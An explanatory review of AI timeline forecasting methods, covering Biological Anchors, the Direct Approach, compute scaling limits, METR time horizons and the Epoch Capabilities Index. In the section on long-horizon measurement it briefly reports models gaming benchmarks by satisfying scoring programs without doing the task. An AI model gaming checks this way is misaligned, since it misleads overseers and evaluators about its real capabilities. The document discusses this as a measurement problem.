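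Scher also measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing score falls. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and knows that the target is reachable. A developer trying to build the first automated coder would have neither advantage, so a forecaster shouldn't simply multiply the growth of frontier compute by 60.

According to the 2026 post, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress also varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Some improvements save little compute in a small model but much more in a large one. There may therefore be no single rate of algorithmic progress, and a forecaster has to choose the rate that best fits the milestone.

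### The Biological Anchors report

Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, is commonly called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first used the human brain to estimate the size of a transformative model. Her central estimate was that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that the model would need ten times as much, since engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which she used to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses.

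Training compute then follows from the formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

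H is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might come only after months when it is learning to run a research project. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

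She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and added three further comparisons. The table gives the weights from her report and the medians from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to it. All figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A model of roughly brain size; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
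| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Roughly brain size; feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Roughly brain size; feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

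The medium-horizon median roughly corresponds to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, 30,000 subjective seconds (about eight hours) per data point, and 10¹⁴ data points. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's. Together they would have performed around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years.

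A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra put the lifetime median much higher because engineers' early designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because developers could already afford that much compute but had not produced a transformative model. For the second reason, she also set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced it for those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra's adjustment removed around 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

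The last step is to compare these requirements with what a developer could afford each year. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She also expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that is affordable by then.

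The results were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that her overall view had originally been close to these results, but said she had since moved her median to about 2040.

### Why the growth rate can matter more than the anchor

A $1 billion training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The medium-horizon median is about 75 million times larger, a gap of nearly eight orders of magnitude. That gap closes in about 7 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms), and in about 17 years if it grows only threefold a year.

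The table repeats this calculation for four anchors and four growth rates. It leaves out algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 and assumes that growth never slows.

| Anchor, and its gap in orders of magnitude | 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 10.7× a year | 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 5.4 | 14 years | 11 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Medium horizon, 7.9 | 20 years | 17 years | 8 years | 7 years |
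| Long horizon, 10.4 | 26 years | 22 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| Evolution, 14.4 | 36 years | 30 years | 14 years | 12 years |

At 15-fold annual growth, developers would reach the evolution anchor slightly sooner than they would reach the short-horizon anchor at 2.5-fold growth, even though the evolution anchor requires a billion times more compute. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to cover at the slowest rate in the table and about 4 at the fastest.

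Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give the slow rate. Annual improvements of 32% in price and 32% in algorithms and a 41% annual increase in spending multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year. She says in her report that, of the four main parts of her model, she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Most of her work went into the distribution of requirements.

Forecasters can also use the growth rate to check the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. If methods became 60 times as efficient every year, they would be nearly 800 million times as efficient after five years. Training runs in 2025 could then have met the medium-horizon requirement, which Cotra stated for 2020 algorithms. No transformative model appeared, so either that requirement is too low or catching up on benchmarks is a poor measure of progress towards such a model. A forecaster who uses the 60-fold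 figure without changing the anchors is combining two incompatible measures.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which replaces the brain comparison with a scaling law. It assumes that a model could do a task if nobody could distinguish its output from a competent person's. A model that could write a whole scientific paper to this standard could presumably do much of a scientist's work.

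The reducible loss is the average amount by which the model's predictions fall short of perfect ones. It determines how quickly an ideal judge, who knows the model's probabilities and the human's, could tell their text apart. From each token, the judge gains evidence equal, on average, to the reducible loss. To be ten times more confident in one answer than the other, the judge needs evidence of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. With Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25, about nine tokens would be enough. If the loss were a hundred times smaller, the judge would need about 900.

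A forecaster using the method therefore chooses how long an output must pass as human, calculates the reducible loss this requires, and uses the scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss. The forecaster also has to guess how much worse real judges are than ideal ones. Suppose the output is 10,000 tokens long and a human expert needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. The reducible loss must then fall to about 0.012. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for Chinchilla, reaching that loss would take nearly nine orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used, or about 4 × 10³² FLOP. With the corrected constants, it would take just over six orders of magnitude more, or about 10³⁰ FLOP.

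Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound because a model might learn to do a job without learning to imitate every detail of how people write. Much of the loss on text comes from names, phrasing and other choices that have little to do with competence. Reinforcement learning also improves performance without first reducing the loss to the required level.

The Direct Approach has an advantage over counting the synapses of a brain because it uses measurements of the kind of system that developers are building. But it extends a fitted curve by six to nine orders of magnitude, and the values chosen for the judge's skill and the length of the output are still matters of opinion. If the expert needed 500 times as much text as an ideal judge rather than 50, the permitted loss would be ten times higher and the compute requirement would fall by about six orders of magnitude. The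 method is most useful as a check on other estimates of the requirement, and it needs the same forecast of compute growth to produce a date.

### The dispute over biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can plot only the first of these. He considers the computation evolution needed to produce the brain a poor guide to how much engineers will need, because their methods will be entirely different.

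Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation differently, just as they use electricity differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because the difference in how they use electricity is obvious. He thinks the same comparison seems reasonable for computation only because people know less about how brains and chips use it. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain at 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

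Yudkowsky then uses history to test Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. If that were right, researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a world champion in 2016. He finds this absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The test is a good one, but it is evidence against the assumed rate of progress as much as against the reliance on biology. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, ten years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of tens of thousands, which is much easier to believe.

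He also expected that estimates of the computing power needed would usually be too high if they were based on today's methods, because researchers gain knowledge, rarely lose it, and actively look for methods that need less computing power. He therefore thought that AGI would probably come well before 2050, though he denied that anybody could say when.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* accepts the approach but questions how much it tells a forecaster. The distribution gives some probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Cotra also entered the price of compute, algorithmic progress and spending as single numbers, and including her uncertainty about them would make the distribution of dates even wider. A forecaster who already thought AI was 10 to 100 years away would therefore barely change their estimate.

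The width of the distribution is less of a problem if growth is fast, because twenty orders of magnitude take about 50 years to cross with growth of 2.5 times a year but under 20 years at 10.7 times a year. A reader of the critique pointed out that adding uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. On that view, the report should have given more probability to transformative AI before 2030.

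Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if developers could afford an extremely wasteful way of building transformative AI this century, discovering a better way would only bring the date forward. This answers the claim that human-level AI must be centuries away, but it does little to help choose between 2030 and 2050, and it depends on the wasteful method working.

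In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report, Karnofsky notes that a developer needs more than computing power. The developer also has to set up training so that the model gets a huge number of attempts at the important tasks, which could be prohibitively difficult when each attempt takes months. But a long task may consist of many short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. If research can be divided in this way, the short-horizon anchor is closer to the truth.

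Later events do not settle which side was right about method. As of early 2026, developers had made rapid progress by scaling up neural networks, as Cotra expected, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought likely had not appeared. But he was right that her median was probably too late. Existing systems can do most tasks that take people a few seconds, yet they have not transformed the world. This makes the shortest horizons implausible, and it is the best evidence against any particular anchor.

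### What the forecast got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the effect of AI automating AI research to Cotra's framework, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared both models' assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson had put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI put it at 200%, a threefold improvement each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential early system, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody could yet train one and work directly on reducing the compute it needed. Without that adjustment,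 her estimate would have been about 70% a year, still far below 200%, so most of the error came from using an easy, well-studied task to estimate progress at the frontier.

The post reports that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, against a forecast of 3.6. But 3.6 is also the measured growth of compute alone, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, also gives about 2.5 for the original assumptions and about 12 for the measured rate. The forecast of 3.6 may include the rapid increase in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. Measured against her post-2025 assumptions, compute growth accounts for nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress accounts for the rest.

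Correcting the growth rate changes the estimated date a great deal. By 2025, five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would have reduced the medium-horizon gap from 7.9 orders of magnitude to about 5.5. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would close the rest in a little over five years, around 2030. The same calculation with Cotra's original rates gives about 2044, and her ceiling on spending and the 10% probability she reserved for still larger requirements push the median later. The rerun of Davidson's model gives a mean date of 2030 for full economic automation, and 2035 in a conservative scenario, though it also changed one assumption besides the growth rates.

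The agreement on 2030 is weaker evidence than it looks. The post-mortem tested the report's inputs against data, but nobody can test the requirement until someone builds a transformative model. If the true requirement were the long-horizon median, the corrected date would be late 2032. Errors in the requirement and the growth rate could also cancel out to give 2030.

Some readers identified the weak point in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two parameters, mainly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that little research supported its figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress and called the model overconfident because it used fixed values instead of distributions. Cotra had varied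 her assumptions, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the medians many forecasters had adopted by 2026.

The framework is still in use. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a version based on time horizons instead of the brain.

### Whether the growth can continue to 2030

These corrected dates assume that the recent growth continues. If training runs grow 3.6 times a year from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, they would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, examines the constraints from power, chips, data and the delays of moving information between chips, and concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. So the trend can probably continue until about then, but with little margin.

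**Power.** In a 2025 report, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the American power industry, expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Few places could connect such a load to the grid in time, so a developer might have to divide the run between several sites or build its own power stations. But electricity costs much less than the chips used for training, so a company that can afford the chips can pay well above the usual price for power. Power constraints are therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

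The main bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips have been advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Manufacturers can expand both within a few years if they trust that demand will last. Developers must also divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. A company could train one very large model by taking chips away from its customers, but it could not repeat that every year. In 2026, Epoch AI thought a shortage of computing power was likely, which suggests that these uses already compete closely for chips.

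In the longer term, the cost of chip factories limits growth in computing power. One reader of the critique of Cotra's report, who works in the industry, estimated that the price of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes roughly 25 years to double. On those trends, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Factory costs would constrain growth well before then, but they would matter little by 2030.

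**Data.** At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can repeat the same text a few times, train on images and video, or have models generate new text. Reinforcement learning also uses compute without needing more human writing, as long as there are enough tasks whose answers a computer can check. A shortage of text therefore need not stop compute from growing, but it may make each additional FLOP less useful than the scaling laws for text suggest.

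In a 2025 report for Epoch AI, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Owen expected that continuing the trend would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025 and its cost grew 2.4-fold each year, it would reach about $80 billion in 2030 and 1% of American GDP, Cotra's ceiling, in 2031 or 2032. Investors would pay for this only if AI revenue grew at a similar pace or they expected it to. The ceiling is a judgement based on past projects such as the Manhattan Project, and a company whose AI was visibly replacing expensive labour might well raise more.

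Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. On Cotra's figures, it would multiply by about 1.36 a year instead of 3.6. Effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year if algorithmic progress continued to triple efficiency annually, and more slowly if researchers lacked the compute to test new ideas. This slowdown would not affect the date for the medium-horizon anchor, because developers would already have reached it. It would delay the long-horizon anchor by one to two years and the evolution anchor from about 2037 to 2040, or to about 2046 if efficiency improved by only 70% a year.

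## Extrapolating measured performance

A forecaster can avoid guessing how much compute a milestone needs by extending a trend in what AI systems already do. This requires a measure that works for many years of models. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them, and then scores can hardly rise. Two measures that cover a longer period are METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

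### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks while it times them. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

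AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. A horizon of five hours means that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, even if the agent finishes them in ten minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

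Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β.

On the original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures shared in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so β was about 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The same curve implies an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

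Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not the method.

### The series and its doubling times

The table's estimates for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release. The GPT-2 figure comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

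| Model and release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

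Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in spring 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR's tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had horizons of about a working week on the new tasks.

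Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and on the tasks:

| Period | Original 170 tasks | 228 tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The familiar seven-month figure comes from the first row. Later estimates are closer to four months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's chart before the November update, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the updated chart.

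The 89-day figure is the least secure of these. METR published no confidence interval for it, and the January series since 2023 includes only 11 models that were the best of their time. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and random noise, and a smaller share to its new testing software. It thinks the new tasks are better, but accepts that they measure a slightly different quantity.

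Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, eightfold if they double every four months, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and a target, then multiplies by the doubling time. A skilled person works about 167 hours in a month, which is 10.4 times the present horizon of 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The table also gives a working year of 2,000 hours and a working month at 80% reliability. The 80% calculation starts from four hours, the horizon that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Mythos Preview at that reliability.

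| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year, 50% | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Working month, 80% | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |

Extrapolations from spring 2026 have models reaching a one-month time horizon, at a 50% success rate, in early 2027, mid-2027 or spring 2028. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected this within five years, if their results carried over to real software work.

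GPT-6 Astra offers an early check. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week should take four to five months at the two faster rates and nine months at the slowest. Astra came out in September 2026, about five months after Mythos Preview. That is only weak evidence for the faster rates, because the figure for Mythos Preview was a lower bound and METR had changed the tasks in between.

*The Customer Is the Builder* runs similar projections 10,000 times with different random samples of models to see how much the dates vary. It warns that the resulting bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. It also calls its dates an extrapolation and not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. A forecaster still has to decide what horizon a milestone requires.

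### Comparing models from different years

The ECI solves the problem of short-lived benchmarks in another way. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers use to compare people who took different tests. The basic formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question or benchmark, and a sets how sharply results on it separate strong models from weak ones. The program estimates all three from a large table of scores.

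Benchmarks that overlap in time link the oldest models to the newest. Suppose, with invented scores and a = 1 throughout, that an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a medium one. The medium benchmark is then 2.9 units harder than the easy one. A second model gets 50% on the medium benchmark, so it is 2.9 units more able than the first. It gets 10% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is 2.2 units harder than the medium one. A third model that gets 50% on the hard benchmark is 5.1 units more able than the first, although no single test could have compared the two usefully.

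The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero and unit size, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian write that the ECI can draw on many more benchmarks than the time horizon, but its points have no meaning outside the index.

The two measures give broadly similar rates of progress. Epoch AI puts growth since late 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR found that this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha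 puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of this kind supports claims about speed. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heat, but nobody knows whether a rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI is as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140. The scores may therefore only rank models. This objection is serious for anybody who claims AI is improving "exponentially". It matters less for predicting when models will reach a particular point on the scale, since that only requires the plotted trend to continue. But the forecaster then has to know which point corresponds to the milestone, which is easier to judge in hours of work than in ECI points.

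### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

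A curve with more adjustable parameters can always match past data more closely, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the earlier models only, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main conclusions held under several ways of choosing which models to include.

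Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration when compared with a single linear trend from 2023 onwards. Two lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Developers increased their use of reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

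A single line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of work that developers have not focused on most in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in the results. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

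Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so we can't tell from the data whether the speed-up happened once or is still going on. This makes little difference for the next year or so. If horizons double in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from 16 hours to a working month takes 12 months, compared with 14 at a constant doubling time. Reaching a working year takes 21 months instead of 28, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. The choice of curve therefore matters most for the most advanced milestones, where there are no data to test it.

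The acceleration may also have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release, argues that companies gained two years of unusually fast progress by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts that growth will return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of spending. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. Otherwise, according to the post, either models could max out these benchmarks without becoming AGI, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The doubling time of 3.6 months measured in November gives no sign of a slowdown during 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

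### How well METR can measure long horizons

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% point to estimate it. The January set had 31 tasks that took people eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest were estimates. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When so few tasks are too hard for a model, a slightly different selection can change its estimated horizon a lot, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

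The error can go in either direction. According to the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, some METR staff thought chance had raised the 50% estimates for Opus 4.6 and other recent models. By contrast, the researcher who reported the 14 solved tasks no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, because agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The November result supports that judgement.

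Cheating adds another uncertainty. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and METR changed or removed some tasks in January partly because they made this easy. Suppose a model legitimately completes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. Its success rate would be 40% if METR counted the cheating as failure, 50% if it left those attempts out, and 60% if it counted them as successes. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, these rates would give horizons of about 10, 16 and 26 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals almost six months of progress.

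The human completion times are another weakness. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the sample of people as very small and biased towards METR's own peers. Naam adds that METR's testers are skilled general programmers, and that an expert in the subject might finish up to ten times faster. If every human time were ten times too long, all the horizons would shrink tenfold, and a one-month horizon would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time. The estimated doubling time would be wrong only if this factor varied with task length, and long tasks have the fewest measurements.

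Nguyen and Fithian found a problem of this second kind. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from 26 models' results, and their version predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

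Models crossed the easy stretch between about 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the tasks rather than the models. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth that followed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. In METR's January figures, that model had a time horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, a doubling about every four months. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals.

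### Reliability

A 50% success rate is a low bar for most work. This is Marcus's main objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, to the alarm over the Mythos Preview result. He also points out that nobody has published horizons at 95% or 99%.

Those horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises one simple possibility in its title, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For GPT-5 on the original tasks, the 99% horizon would be two minutes, whereas METR's logistic curve gives about 30 seconds. GPT-5's measured 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is closer to the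 logistic curve and suggests that the model also failed some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

How much this matters depends on the job. If somebody can easily check the result, an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful, because they can run it again. Five attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time if they were independent, but in practice they are far from independent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least sometimes but only four of them reliably, and it never solved the other five. Where errors are serious or hard to notice, the 80% horizon is the better guide, though even that may overstate what the agent can do reliably.

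The 80% series may also have accelerated less. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw a burst of improvement up to OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and then a return to the earlier slope. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon was well above the trend. A forecaster who cares about dependable automation has reason to use the slower columns of the projection above.

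### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR needs tasks that a program can score, so it leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin lists differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledged: the agents don't have to work with anybody else, their mistakes usually have no lasting consequences, and they seldom have to ration a limited resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

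Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16, and found similar trends for tidier and messier tasks. But the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Second Thoughts reports that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore shows little about work as messy as research.

METR's November update tested some of that work directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Both tasks tested judgement, which a superhuman AI researcher would need.

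METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. Agents were good value for small improvements but fell behind people on larger ones, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

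Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks, meaning how long a task can take a person before models' success rate falls below 80%, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

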